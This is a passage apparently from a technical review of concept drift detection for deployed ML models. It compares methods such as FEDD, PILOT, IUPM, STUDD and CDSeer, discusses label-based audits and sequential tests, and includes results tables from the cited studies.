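The original eight features depend little on the level of a series. If the bicorrelation uses values measured from their average, adding a constant to the series changes none of the eight. FEDD can detect a sudden jump in level only while the jump lies inside the current window. Suppose a server's memory use varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and then jumps by 10 points. A jump in the middle of the current window doubles the variance, but the features return to normal once the window has moved past it.

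A slow rise hardly registers. If memory use climbs by 10 points over nine months, it rises by about half a point in any two-week window, which increases the variance within that window by less than 0.1%. Yet a forecaster trained only on lower values may predict the new ones badly.

This may explain a result in *Time Series Forecasting in the Presence of Concept Drift*, where Oliveira, Cavalcante and colleagues compared FEDD with ECDD, which applies the same kind of moving average to a model's forecast errors. Both detectors triggered retraining of the same kind of small neural network. The table shows the average absolute error on three American stock indices, using the settings that gave each method its best forecasts.

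| Index | Never retrained | Retrained by FEDD | Retrained by ECDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 2.52 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Nasdaq | 4.37 | 1.11 | 0.008 |
| S&P 500 | 16.2 | 0.58 | 0.006 |

FEDD's errors were about four times ECDD's on the Dow Jones and more than 100 times ECDD's on the other two indices. Oliveira and colleagues say this is because FEDD does not monitor the model's errors, so the model can become inadequate without triggering an alarm. The indices grew to many times their starting values over the decades in the data, a kind of change that FEDD's eight features describe poorly.

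On 120 artificial series whose generating rule changed suddenly every 2,000 values, forecasts with FEDD were about as accurate as those with ECDD, or slightly more accurate. FEDD can therefore raise useful alarms when the pattern of a series changes, although ECDD balanced false alarms and delay better.

Cavalcante argues against monitoring errors because they depend on the model. A badly trained model can cause false alarms, and the series can change while the error stays the same. The false alarms are a real weakness. Missing a change that doesn't affect the error matters to a trader or anyone else who wants to know about changes in the series, but much less to someone deciding when to retrain. Oliveira and colleagues themselves note that a model that still forecasts well does not need retraining.

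### ETFE and entropy

Ding and Luo (2019), in *The Entropy-Based Time Domain Feature Extraction for Online Concept Drift Detection*, also monitor features of the series, but they first split it into fast and slow movements. Their method, ETFE, does this with empirical mode decomposition:

1. Draw one smooth curve through all the peaks of the series and another through all the troughs.
2. Subtract the average of the two curves. Repeat until what remains swings evenly around zero. This is the fastest component.
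3. Subtract that component from the series and repeat the process on the rest to get the next fastest.
4. Stop when the rest only rises or only falls.

The curves tend to be inaccurate at the ends of the data, where there are no further peaks or troughs to fit them to. ETFE extends the series at each end with a mirror image and deletes the extensions afterwards.

ETFE then measures the irregularity of each component by its entropy. Ding and Luo compare six versions. Permutation entropy, for example, depends only on the order of neighbouring values. Three successive values can come in six orders. If all six are equally common, the entropy is at its maximum, and if the series always rises, it is zero. A series that keeps its pattern but swings twice as widely therefore has the same permutation entropy. A weighted version corrects for this by counting large movements more.

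The alarm tests whether the entropy values are better described as two groups than as one. For q values split after the first m:

G = m ln(S / S₁) + (q − m) ln(S / S₂)

S is the variance of all q values, and S₁ and S₂ are the variances of the two parts. If both parts have the same mean and variance, G is zero. If each part has 50 values with a variance of 1, and the means differ by 2, the overall variance is 2 and G is 100 × ln 2, or about 69. G also rises if only the variance changes, which a comparison of averages would miss.

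Ding and Luo tested ETFE on artificial series and on brain recordings of newborns in which seizures had been marked. ETFE shows in more detail than FEDD which time scale has changed. However, it has to decompose the series again as new values arrive, which takes a lot of computation for an owner with thousands of series.

### FEDD on a bank's servers

*Prepared for the Unknown* used FEDD for its tests at the bank ING, partly because ETFE is resource-intensive. The bank's internal rules on extracting model outputs ruled out detectors that monitor forecast errors. FEDD needs little storage because it keeps only the current window, the reference features and the past distances.

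ING forecasts how much processor (CPU) and memory capacity its servers will need. The study covered eight machines from February to November 2023, with one CPU series and one memory series for each. Every series had its own model, a set of decision trees trained on the first eight weeks of hourly data and tuned on the next two. The models' inputs were calendar information and the series' own past, which suits FEDD.

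Each week the model forecast the following two weeks. If FEDD had raised an alarm during the week, the researchers retrained the model at the end of that week on all the data so far. They waited until then because a data scientist has to check each new model, and an alarm may come outside working hours. They compared this with ING's existing practice of retraining every month. In the table, a plus sign means the FEDD-triggered model forecast better than the monthly one.

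| Machine | CPU forecasts | CPU retrainings saved | Memory forecasts | Memory retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.7% | 67% | +1.5% | 50% |
| 2 | −2.1% | 67% | −1.0% | 50% |
| 3 | −5.7% | 50% | −19.2% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 50% | +5.4% | 50% |
| 5 | −2.2% | 57% | −3.7% | 57% |
| 6 | +1.1% | 50% | −3.0% | 50% |
| 7 | −1.1% | 67% | +4.4% | 67% |
| 8 | +2.2% | 50% | +3.5% | 50% |

FEDD gave better forecasts on seven series, worse ones on eight and equal ones on one. On average, its forecasts were 0.8 percent worse, but with Machine 3 excluded they were better by about the same amount. So for most series, retraining half as often or less made little difference to accuracy.

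FEDD showed no obvious weakness on slow decline. Without retraining, memory forecast error rose gradually on five machines (2, 4, 6, 7 and 8). Retraining triggered by FEDD did better than monthly retraining on three of these and slightly worse on the other two. On Machine 1, FEDD also detected a sudden change in CPU use and a later, more gradual one.

The researchers trace the poor results on Machine 3 to short, sudden changes in quick succession. FEDD raised an alarm near hour 2,000, but the retrained model had little post-change data to learn from. FEDD then raised no alarm for about 1,000 hours, although the series changed considerably. This is probably because FEDD pauses after each alarm while a new reference window fills (step 6). The researchers suggest keeping the monthly schedule for series like these and using FEDD for the rest.

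The pause may also account for much of the saving. The reference window was eight weeks long, so if FEDD had to collect a full new one after every alarm, it could trigger at most about one retraining every two months, half the monthly rate. The smallest saving in the table is exactly 50 percent. The study did not test a schedule of retraining every two months, so it does not show whether FEDD's timing was better than retraining less often.

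FEDD's features require a continuous series, but server records have gaps whenever a system fails or restarts for an update. The researchers closed each gap by joining the values on either side. If a whole Saturday is missing, however, Sunday morning directly follows Friday night and the weekly pattern shifts by a day. The researchers noticed no false alarms from this, but they advise monitoring the number of missing values alongside FEDD.

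### FEDD for anomaly detection

In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2024), Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues tested FEDD on models that look for abnormal points in a series. They used 67 hourly series of Yahoo's internet traffic, each one to two months long, and 17 series of Amazon server measurements from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), taken every five minutes for 5 to 17 days. The models were neural networks that compress a series and then reconstruct it. They flag a point as abnormal if the reconstruction error is larger than any seen in training.

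They trained on the first half of each series and tested on the second. The periodic policy retrained every week on Yahoo and every day on NAB, while the triggered policy retrained at those times only if FEDD had detected drift. The table shows F1 scores.

| Policy | Yahoo | NAB |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Periodic, all past data | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| FEDD, all past data | 0.40 | 0.34 |
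| Periodic, newest data only | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FEDD, newest data only | 0.41 | 0.36 |

FEDD kept most of the benefit of periodic retraining on NAB, but less than half on Yahoo when retraining used only the newest data. The loss on Yahoo was mainly in recall. The model found 55 percent of the abnormal points with FEDD and 59 percent with periodic retraining, while the precision of its warnings was almost the same.

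Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that FEDD misses some of the drifts that matter. This is plausible, but the series were also very short. NAB had at most nine test days, so a detector that pauses after each alarm had little time to raise a second one. FEDD flagged more than half of the series in both datasets in the first test period. The study does not give the total number of retrainings, so we cannot tell how much work FEDD saved in exchange for the lower accuracy on Yahoo.

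Retraining on the newest data did not help every model. The score of an older method that detects anomalies in the frequencies of a series fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on Yahoo when the researchers retrained it this way, probably because it needs a long stretch of data.

### Learning a trigger from forecast errors

FEDD monitors the series and ignores the model. PILOT takes the opposite approach and learns from the model's own errors when to retrain. Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, describe it in a paper for a conference in February 2027. No one can supply true labels for "retraining was necessary here", so PILOT makes a substitute from past data:

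1. Train the forecaster, freeze it, and record its errors on a later stretch of data.
2. At each point in that stretch, calculate how much the mean squared error of the next 48 hours exceeds that of the previous 48. This is the substitute label.
3. Describe the recent errors by their average, their size and their longer-running averages over the last 24 steps.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the substitute label from that description.
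5. In use, retrain the forecaster when the network's score is more than one standard deviation above its own average so far, but never within 100 hours of the last retraining.

PILOT uses a forecast's errors only after the whole forecast period has passed. Each forecast in the tests covered 96 steps, so the latest usable error came from a forecast made four days earlier for hourly data and more than three months earlier for daily exchange rates.

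Kwak and colleagues compared seven policies on eight standard datasets covering electricity transformers, electricity use, exchange rates, weather and road traffic. They used a linear forecaster, DLinear, and two neural networks, iTransformer and TimesNet. UPF, the method by Regol and colleagues, forecasts future errors, and KSWIN applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to recent errors. The table shows each policy's average rank by forecast error, where 1 is best.

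| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.92 |
| Periodic | 2.73 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| KSWIN | 3.81 | 5.13 | 3.58 |
| ADWIN | 4.13 | 3.21 | 3.71 |
| UPF | 4.15 | 4.92 | 3.73 |
| CARA | 4.85 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Never retrained | 6.33 | 4.35 | 6.17 |

PILOT ranked first with every forecaster, but its lead over retraining on a simple schedule was small. With DLinear, their errors differed by less than 1.2 percent on every dataset. The gaps were larger with iTransformer, where PILOT did 5.5 percent better on one set of electrical transformer readings and 12.5 percent worse on exchange rates. PILOT retrained about 18 times per dataset on average and the schedule 21 times, so PILOT saved little retraining.

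KSWIN uses a test meant for independent data, so it raises too many alarms on overlapping forecasts. On the four transformer datasets, the minimum gap of 100 hours between retrainings allowed about 35 of them. KSWIN triggered between 30 and 34, which means it raised an alarm almost as soon as each gap ended. With iTransformer, it ranked below never retraining.

To separate the effect of good timing from that of frequent retraining, Kwak and colleagues also ran DLinear with a "uniform" policy that retrained as often as PILOT but at even intervals. PILOT did better on seven of the eight datasets, which they take as evidence for its timing. But the uniform policy did surprisingly badly compared with their periodic policy. The table shows mean squared error, with the number of retrainings in brackets.

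| Dataset | Never retrained | Periodic | Uniform | PILOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1, hourly | 0.457 | 0.451 (16) | 0.562 (17) | 0.450 (17) |
| Transformer 2, hourly | 0.234 | 0.218 (16) | 0.240 (14) | 0.219 (14) |
| Electricity use | 0.196 | 0.196 (25) | 0.204 (32) | 0.196 (32) |
| Road traffic | 0.655 | 0.642 (17) | 0.642 (16) | 0.641 (16) |

On the first transformer, the uniform and periodic policies both retrained at even intervals and about equally often, yet the uniform policy's error was 24 percent higher, probably because of some other difference between the two set-ups. The periodic policy is therefore the safer comparison, and PILOT's timing has almost no benefit over it with DLinear.

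Kwak and colleagues also measured how often each policy's retrainings happened while the error of a never-retrained model was rising. The share was 71 percent for PILOT, 52 percent for ADWIN, and 48 percent for the schedule. Since a schedule ignores the data, 48 percent is roughly what chance would give, and ADWIN did barely better. PILOT has an advantage on this measure because it learned to predict rising error. Even so, it did not retrain at all in more than half of the periods of rising error.

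A predicted rise in error may not mean that retraining will help. In one test with TimesNet, the researchers replaced PILOT's predictions with the true future rise in error, which would be unknown in practice. Forecasts got worse on seven of the eight datasets, by 2.6 percent on average across all eight. The researchers suggest that the network's predictions smooth out noise in the substitute label. Another possible reason is that errors often rise because the next few days are hard to forecast, and a new model would forecast them no better. Training PILOT on the measured benefit of retraining instead gave slightly better forecasts with TimesNet but worse ones with the other two forecasters.

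PILOT's substitute label compares neighbouring windows, so it is also insensitive to slow decline. PILOT would probably still retrain often enough to keep up, because its threshold is one standard deviation above the average of its past scores, and some scores will exceed that in almost any series. For the same reason, it would probably keep retraining when the series is stable.

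## Estimating accuracy without labels, and buying a few labels

The owner of a forecasting model gets true values automatically, but a hospital has to pay doctors to label X-rays, and a lender has to wait to see which loans default. When labels are expensive or slow to arrive, a model's owner can estimate its accuracy from unlabelled cases or pay for labels on a small sample. The invisibility argument implies that an estimate made without labels must assume something about P(Y|X), and real drift can make that assumption false without anyone noticing.

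### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a probability with each prediction. If a model is 90 percent confident in each of 100 predictions, and its confidence is accurate, about 90 of them are right, so its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this idea. Suppose a model was right on 90 percent of its labelled test cases, with an average confidence of 93 percent, and its average confidence on the latest batch is 85 percent.

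- Average confidence takes the 85 percent at face value.
- Difference of confidence subtracts the fall in confidence from the known accuracy, giving 90 − 8, or 82 percent.
- Threshold confidence finds the confidence level that 90 percent of the test cases exceeded, to match the known accuracy. If 78 percent of the new cases exceed that level, the estimate is 78 percent.

All three assume that a given level of confidence still means the same chance of being right. In the A/B example, the model's confidence stays at 90 percent, so the estimates would not change while accuracy fell to 60 percent. Solozobov's companion paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), therefore recommends confidence as an indicator only when there is no real drift.

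Input drift can also make the estimate wrong. Suppose a model assigns 80 percent confidence to every prediction but is correct for 90 percent of salaried applicants and 70 percent of self-employed ones. When the two groups are the same size, its confidence matches its overall accuracy. If the self-employed share rises to 80 percent, accuracy falls to 74 percent while confidence stays at 80 percent, even though P(Y|X) has not changed. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that models with accurate confidence on their original data often lose it after input drift.

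Estimates of this kind are still improving. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that uses a wider range of confidence scores and cuts the error in estimated classification accuracy by 36.4 percent compared with existing methods. According to the paper, MOVAL can inform safe deployment but not guarantee it.

### Carrying old labels forward with IUPM

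Koebler and colleagues designed Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring (IUPM) for gradual drift. It estimates labels for new cases by tracing those cases back, batch by batch, to old cases with known labels.

1. Start with a batch of labelled cases.
2. When an unlabelled batch arrives, find the cheapest way to turn the previous batch into the new one, where moving a case costs the square of the distance. This is an optimal transport problem. Its solution links each new case to one or more earlier cases, with weights that add up to 1.
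3. Follow the links back through every batch to the labelled cases. Mathematically, this means multiplying the tables of weights together.
4. Give each new case a mixture of the original labels. A case with 70 percent of its weight on 1s has an estimated 70 percent chance of having the label 1.
5. Compare these estimates with the model's predictions. If the model predicts 1 for that case, it has an estimated 70 percent chance of being right. The average over the batch is the estimated accuracy.

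The small steps matter because matching distant batches directly can assign the wrong labels. Suppose two groups of cases sit on opposite sides of a circle and move around it by 2 degrees per batch. After 90 batches they have swapped places, so the inputs look the same as at the start but every label is reversed. Matching each batch to the one before it follows each group to its new position, while matching the last batch directly to the first would give every case the wrong label.

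IUPM also measures how uncertain its estimate is. If a prediction has an estimated chance q of being right, the standard deviation of its correctness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0 when q is 0 or 1, and 0.5 when q is 0.5. When the average standard deviation over the batch exceeds 0.1, IUPM sends the most uncertain half of the batch for labeling. The true labels replace the estimated ones and carry forward to later batches.

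The method assumes that if two cases in successive batches are a distance c apart, their label probabilities differ by at most L × c, where L is a constant. Koebler and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy then grows by at most L × ε per batch, where ε is the distance between the two batches' input distributions. With L at 0.5 and ε at 0.02, the error can grow by at most one percentage point per batch.

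Two identical inputs are a distance of zero apart, so the assumption does not allow P(Y|X) to change for inputs that stay the same. In the A/B example, IUPM would link new As to old As and continue to estimate 90 percent accuracy. The uncertainty would not change either, remaining at 0.3 if each new A links equally to all the earlier As. Because this exceeds the threshold of 0.1, IUPM would request labels for half of every batch. Those labels would reveal the drop, but IUPM would have been requesting them before the change too. That threshold is much better suited to tasks such as recognising digits, where the right label is rarely in doubt, than to forecasting defaults.

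The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points. The first three columns cover artificial two-dimensional datasets whose classes rotated or moved over 100 steps, and the model was a neural network. The digits rotated by 180 degrees over 20 steps, and the last column averages the error across seven gradual changes to photographs, such as blur.

| Method | Clusters | Moons | Circles | Digits | Photographs |
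|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 44.0 | 35.3 | 32.4 | 49.3 | 9.5 |
| Difference of confidence | 44.9 | 37.0 | 34.7 | 51.8 | 9.5 |
| Threshold confidence | 43.5 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 48.4 | 6.6 |
| Direct matching to the first batch | 46.7 | 23.2 | 7.4 | 21.9 | 13.5 |
| IUPM, no new labels | 30.4 | 10.2 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| IUPM, with label requests | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |

IUPM did best in every column, but without new labels its estimates on the clusters were still wrong by 30 points on average. Adding labels fixed this. On the artificial data, IUPM used 10 to 15 batches of 100 labels, or 5 to 7.5 percent of the 20,000 cases. When Koebler and colleagues chose the cases to label at random instead, the estimates were about equally accurate, but IUPM used more than twice as many batches.

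The experiments did not compare IUPM with labeling a plain random sample from every batch. On the moons dataset, 1,000 labels would have allowed ten per step. When accuracy is between 50 and 90 percent, an estimate from ten labels is typically off by 7 to 12 percentage points, so IUPM probably made better use of its labels there.

In a test on real drift, a classifier trained on American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 was used to classify students in later portraits as male or female. Its accuracy held steady until 1966, dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. Koebler and colleagues suggest that accuracy dropped because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's around 1930. Only IUPM detected the drop, and it needed new labels to track the recovery.

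Checking the smoothness assumption also takes labels. Koebler and colleagues estimate L from the closest pair of cases with different labels in successive batches, using 100 portraits per year. The resulting error limit correlated with the actual error at 0.56. An owner with 100 random labels per batch could instead measure accuracy directly, with a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points.

### Using a second model in place of labels

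*STUDD* (Student–Teacher approach for Unsupervised Drift Detection; Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) monitors how well a student model imitates the deployed model, called the teacher.

1. Train the teacher on labelled cases as usual.
2. Replace the labels of those cases with the teacher's predictions, and train the student on the result.
3. Give each new case to both models and record whether they disagree.
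4. Run an error-based detector, in this case Page–Hinkley, on the disagreements as if they were errors.
5. After an alarm, obtain labels for the latest 500 or 1,000 cases and retrain both models.

STUDD can detect real drift only if the inputs also move to regions where the student copies the teacher badly. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that without labels they can use only the input distribution, P(X).

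The evaluation of STUDD used 19 data streams, with random forests for both models. The score is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The share of labels includes those in the initial training data.

| Stream | Never retrained | STUDD | Retrained after every window | Labels used by STUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, abrupt drift | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 19% |
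| Body posture | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 4% |
| Electricity | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 18% |
| Gas sensors | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 43% |
| Credit scoring | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1% |
| Bike rentals | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 6% |

STUDD did better than a never-retrained model on eight of the 19 streams, tied with it on nine and did worse on two. On average, it used fewer labels than the other detectors, but it also had the worst average rank for accuracy. On the bike rental stream, it raised no alarm and the model stayed almost useless. A detector that tested each input separately raised alarms almost constantly on that stream and matched the score of regular retraining. The inputs had therefore changed, but without increasing the disagreement between student and teacher.

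Partial or late labels were usually more useful than a student model. When half of the labels were available, error-based detectors on average ranked above STUDD, the student-model method, even when those labels arrived 4,000 cases late. STUDD became competitive only when labels were scarce.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, instead train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. The second model only has to separate the cases with the largest errors from those with the smallest, not predict the size of each error accurately. Unlike most data-based detectors, this method can ignore input drift towards cases the deployed model handles well. But it assumes that the same kinds of case remain difficult. If real drift makes an easy kind of case difficult, the second model will still class it as easy. Amoukou and colleagues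 note that without labels, an owner cannot know for certain whether the alarm is reliable.

### Label-free monitors in finance

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-based detector developed at American Express for very large datasets. Some of the best measures of distance between two samples are slow to compute because the work grows with the square or cube of the sample size. The detector therefore splits the training, reference and recent data into small batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a recent batch, then uses a t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ on average.

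In the simulations, batching allowed samples of 5,000 cases for one distance measure, while a standard permutation test could handle only 76 in the same computing time. The simulated data had 100 normally distributed inputs and drifted abruptly. The table shows how often four versions missed a change, with false alarms held at about 5 percent. The first three use batches, and the last tests each input separately.

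| Change in the inputs | Maximum mean discrepancy | Earth mover's distance | Relative entropy | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means rise by 0.03 standard deviations | 25% | 91% | 98% | 0% |
| Variances rise by 1% | 96% | 16% | 16% | 95% |
| Correlations rise from 0 to 0.07 | 3% | 90% | 0% | 98% |

No single distance worked for every change, so an owner would need to know what kind of drift to expect or run several tests. A small neural network trained on a record of past drifts to combine four tests was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the best single test.

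Tan and colleagues state that a detector without labels cannot find real drift unless P(X) also changes. Their test requires no assumption about P(Y|X), but an owner who retrains when it raises an alarm assumes that changes in the inputs come with changes in accuracy. The simulations contain no deployed model, so they cannot test this assumption. Many of the changes in the table are so small that they would rarely matter in deployment.

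Solozobov's loan monitors have the same blind spot, as the experiment with flipped outcomes showed. Solozobov also added random noise to three of the inputs, with a standard deviation up to twice the input's own. This changed the combined alarm level in only one year out of ten, because natural changes had already set off most of the monitors. The monitors' individual readings did change, but a lender would have no noise-free copy of its data for comparison.

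One of the monitors might have fired without any drift. Its threshold is an entropy of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a model that gave every borrower the actual 2009 default rate of 13 percent would score 0.56. The default rate rose to 27 percent by 2017, but Solozobov does not report the model's accuracy in any year, so readers cannot tell whether the alarms came when the model was less accurate. Solozobov recommends regular audits with true labels to catch what the monitors miss.

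### How many labels an audit needs

In a random audit, the owner obtains labels for a random sample of recent cases and counts the model's errors. This measures the error rate directly, so it requires no assumption about P(Y|X). Suppose the normal error rate is 10 percent, and the owner wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

1. At an error rate of 10 percent, the measured rate in n cases has a standard error of 0.3/√n. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the threshold must be 1.645 standard errors higher, at 0.10 + 0.4935/√n.
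2. At 12 percent, the standard error is 0.325/√n. For an 80 percent chance of an alarm, the threshold must be 0.842 standard errors lower, at 0.12 − 0.2735/√n.
3. The two thresholds are equal when 0.02 = 0.767/√n, which gives n = (0.767/0.02)², or about 1,470 labels.

The owner raises an alarm if the sample contains 166 errors or more. Halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of labels.

| Rise in error rate to detect | Labels needed |
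|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 5,730 |
| 10% to 12% | 1,470 |
| 10% to 15% | 250 |
| 10% to 20% | 69 |

The number of labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy does not depend on how many cases the model handles. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, argue that labels are too expensive for drift detection, giving the example of a hate-speech classifier for Twitter. Labelling 0.5 percent of 500 million tweets a day, or 2.5 million tweets, would cost $50,000 and occupy 350 workers. But labelling 1,470 random tweets at the same price per tweet would cost about $29. If hate speech is rare, the classifier's owner would need extra labels for the tweets that contain it, but still far fewer than 2.5 million.

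Audits also detect slow drift well, because they compare the model with a fixed standard. In the running example, the error rate climbs from 10 to 15 percent over a year. An audit of 1,470 cases after three months has a 48 percent chance of raising an alarm. With a second audit at six months, the chance of at least one alarm rises to 96 percent.

But an audit can use only labels that someone can supply. A doctor can label an X-ray today, but no expert can say for certain whether a new loan will default. Solozobov puts the label delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer loans and 30 to 180 days for fraud. Auditing only a sample of cases costs less but doesn't shorten this wait. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

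### Why repeated audits need a sequential test

The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to a single audit. If the model stays stable, monthly audits have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, and weekly audits have a 93 percent chance. Checking the result after every label and stopping as soon as it looks significant raises the false-alarm rate in the same way.

A sequential test allows for repeated checks. For a rise from 10 to 12 percent, it works as follows.

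1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each error, multiply the score by 0.12/0.10, or 1.2. After each correct prediction, multiply it by 0.88/0.90, or about 0.978.
3. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

The score measures how much better a 12 percent error rate explains the results than a 10 percent rate does. If the true rate is 10 percent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the owner checks it. If the true rate is 12 percent from the start, the score reaches 20 and triggers the alarm after about 1,450 labels on average, though some runs take much longer.

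The score tends to shrink while the model is stable, which delays later alarms. If the error rate rises after 5,000 labels of normal performance, the test typically needs more than 6,000 further labels to detect the rise. The owner can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. That turns the test into CUSUM, which limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one.

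Solozobov's system accumulates evidence similarly and also uses a limit of 20. But its evidence comes from changes in the inputs and predictions, so the score of 26.7 it reached by 2018 does not imply a higher error rate.

### Requesting labels only after an alarm

*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) requests labels only when a label-free detector signals possible drift. One version monitors the model's uncertainty, and the other runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each input variable. An alarm in the first version works as follows, where N is the number of cases in the model's original training set.

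1. Request labels for the N cases before the alarm and the N cases after it.
2. Train a new classifier on the older half and test it on the newer half, then do the reverse.
3. Shuffle all 2N cases, split them in two and repeat the test many times.
4. If the errors between the real halves are unusually high compared with the shuffled ones, confirm the drift and retrain the model on the newer half. Otherwise, dismiss the alarm.

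For a model with 1,000 training cases, checking each suspected drift requires 2,000 labels, more than an audit needs to detect a two-point rise. If the alarm is correct, some of those labels can be used for retraining.

On seven of eight artificial streams, the uncertainty version used labels for 13 to 35 percent of cases and was more precise than DDM, which used every label. It caught more drifts than DDM on three of the seven and about as many or slightly fewer on the other four. On the eighth stream, 4CR, P(X) never changes. Both versions requested no labels and missed every drift, while DDM and HDDM caught nearly all of them. The method uses labels only to dismiss false alarms from its label-free detector, so it can catch real drift only when the inputs drift too.

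The table shows the uncertainty version on three real streams.

| Stream | Labels used | Drifts caught | Accuracy | Accuracy, never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | 31% | 100% | 85% | 57% |
| Typing rhythm | 14% | 14% | 88% | 56% |
| Body posture | 15% | 100% | 56% | 46% |

On the newsgroup messages, the version that tests each input separately detected no drift, so it used no labels. The choice of label-free detector therefore determines whether an owner ever gets the evidence that labels could provide.

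### CDSeer's steady supply of labels

In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) present CDSeer, a method they developed with the telecommunications company Ericsson. CDSeer collects a few labels all the time, so it does not depend on a label-free alarm.

1. Take the latest 1,000 cases and group similar ones into clusters, with no more clusters than 1 percent of the cases.
2. Ask an expert to label one case from each cluster. The expert can skip some or choose an easier case from the same cluster.
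3. Keep the 15 newest labels and spread them to all 1,000 cases according to similarity.
4. Train a second model, the inspector, on these estimated labels.
5. Compare the inspector's predictions with the deployed model's, and run Page–Hinkley on the disagreements.

The set-up resembles STUDD's, except that the inspector learns from new labels and can therefore respond when only P(Y|X) changes. In the A/B example, if seven of the stored labels belong to A cases, the chance that most of them are 0s is 0.3 percent before the change and 29 percent after it. When most are 0s, an inspector that follows the majority will disagree with the deployed model about every A case, which is half of all cases.

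CDSeer assumes that cases in the same cluster usually have the same label. If real drift affects only part of a cluster, the one labelled case may come from the unaffected part, and CDSeer will apply its label to the rest.

Pham and colleagues tested CDSeer on three streams with two known drifts each and no input drift. ROUTER contains Ericsson's records of network congestion, and SEA and Sine are artificial. The researchers compared CDSeer with Page–Hinkley, which used every label, and with ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels according to the model's confidence.

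| Stream | Detector | Labels used | Drifts caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUTER | CDSeer | 0.6% | 100% | 71% |
| ROUTER | ECHO | 48% | 100% | 14% |
| ROUTER | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| SEA | CDSeer | 0.6% | 80% | 62% |
| SEA | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| SEA | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sine | CDSeer | 0.6% | 80% | 48% |
| Sine | ECHO | 0.03% | 50% | 100% |
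| Sine | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |

This is good evidence that a few labels can reveal real drift that no input monitor could find. On ROUTER, CDSeer used about 280 labels in a month, requested in 80 sessions, while ECHO made 22,459 separate requests. The 0.6 percent covers only detection, so retraining after an alarm needs more labels.

Pham and colleagues do not report detection delays, and they tested only two drifts per stream. On three further streams without known drifts, they used Page–Hinkley's alarms as the standard, and only 15 to 30 percent of CDSeer's alarms matched them. When CDSeer's alarms triggered retraining, accuracy rose from 66 to 77 percent on Electricity, but only from 96.6 to 96.8 percent on ROUTER. They did not compare CDSeer with Request-and-Reverify or a random audit. In the running example, an audit with 280 labels could detect a rise in the error rate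 from 10 to 15 percent, but not from 10 to 12 percent.

Later work, such as IUPM and the error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues, has mostly tried to do more with unlabelled data. Solozobov also points to a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild input drift and is designed to diagnose the cause of harmful changes.

### What happens when an owner labels only uncertain cases

Labelling the cases a model is least confident about is an efficient way to improve the model, but a poor way to check its accuracy. Suppose a model is confident about 80 percent of cases and wrong on 5 percent of them, and uncertain about the other 20 percent and wrong on 30 percent of them. Its overall error rate is 10 percent. Real drift then raises the error rate on the confident cases to 7.5 percent, and the overall rate to 12 percent. If the owner audits only uncertain cases, they will measure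 an error rate of 30 percent both before and after the change, no matter how many labels they buy.

On the Sine stream, ECHO requested labels for only 0.03 percent of cases, or about five in total, even though the first drift reverses every label. Pham and colleagues found that too few cases had low enough confidence to qualify for labeling. Sethi and Kantardzic's own detector, MD3, monitors the share of cases near the model's decision boundary, which does not change when the model becomes wrong about cases far from the boundary. IUPM measures uncertainty from its estimated labels instead of the model's confidence, but it will also leave a case unchecked if the labels it carries forward all agree.

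An owner can still label uncertain cases more often without biasing the audit, as long as every case has a known chance of selection. If the owner labels one in 10 uncertain cases and one in 50 confident ones, each error found among the uncertain cases counts as 10 errors, and each error found among the confident cases counts as 50.
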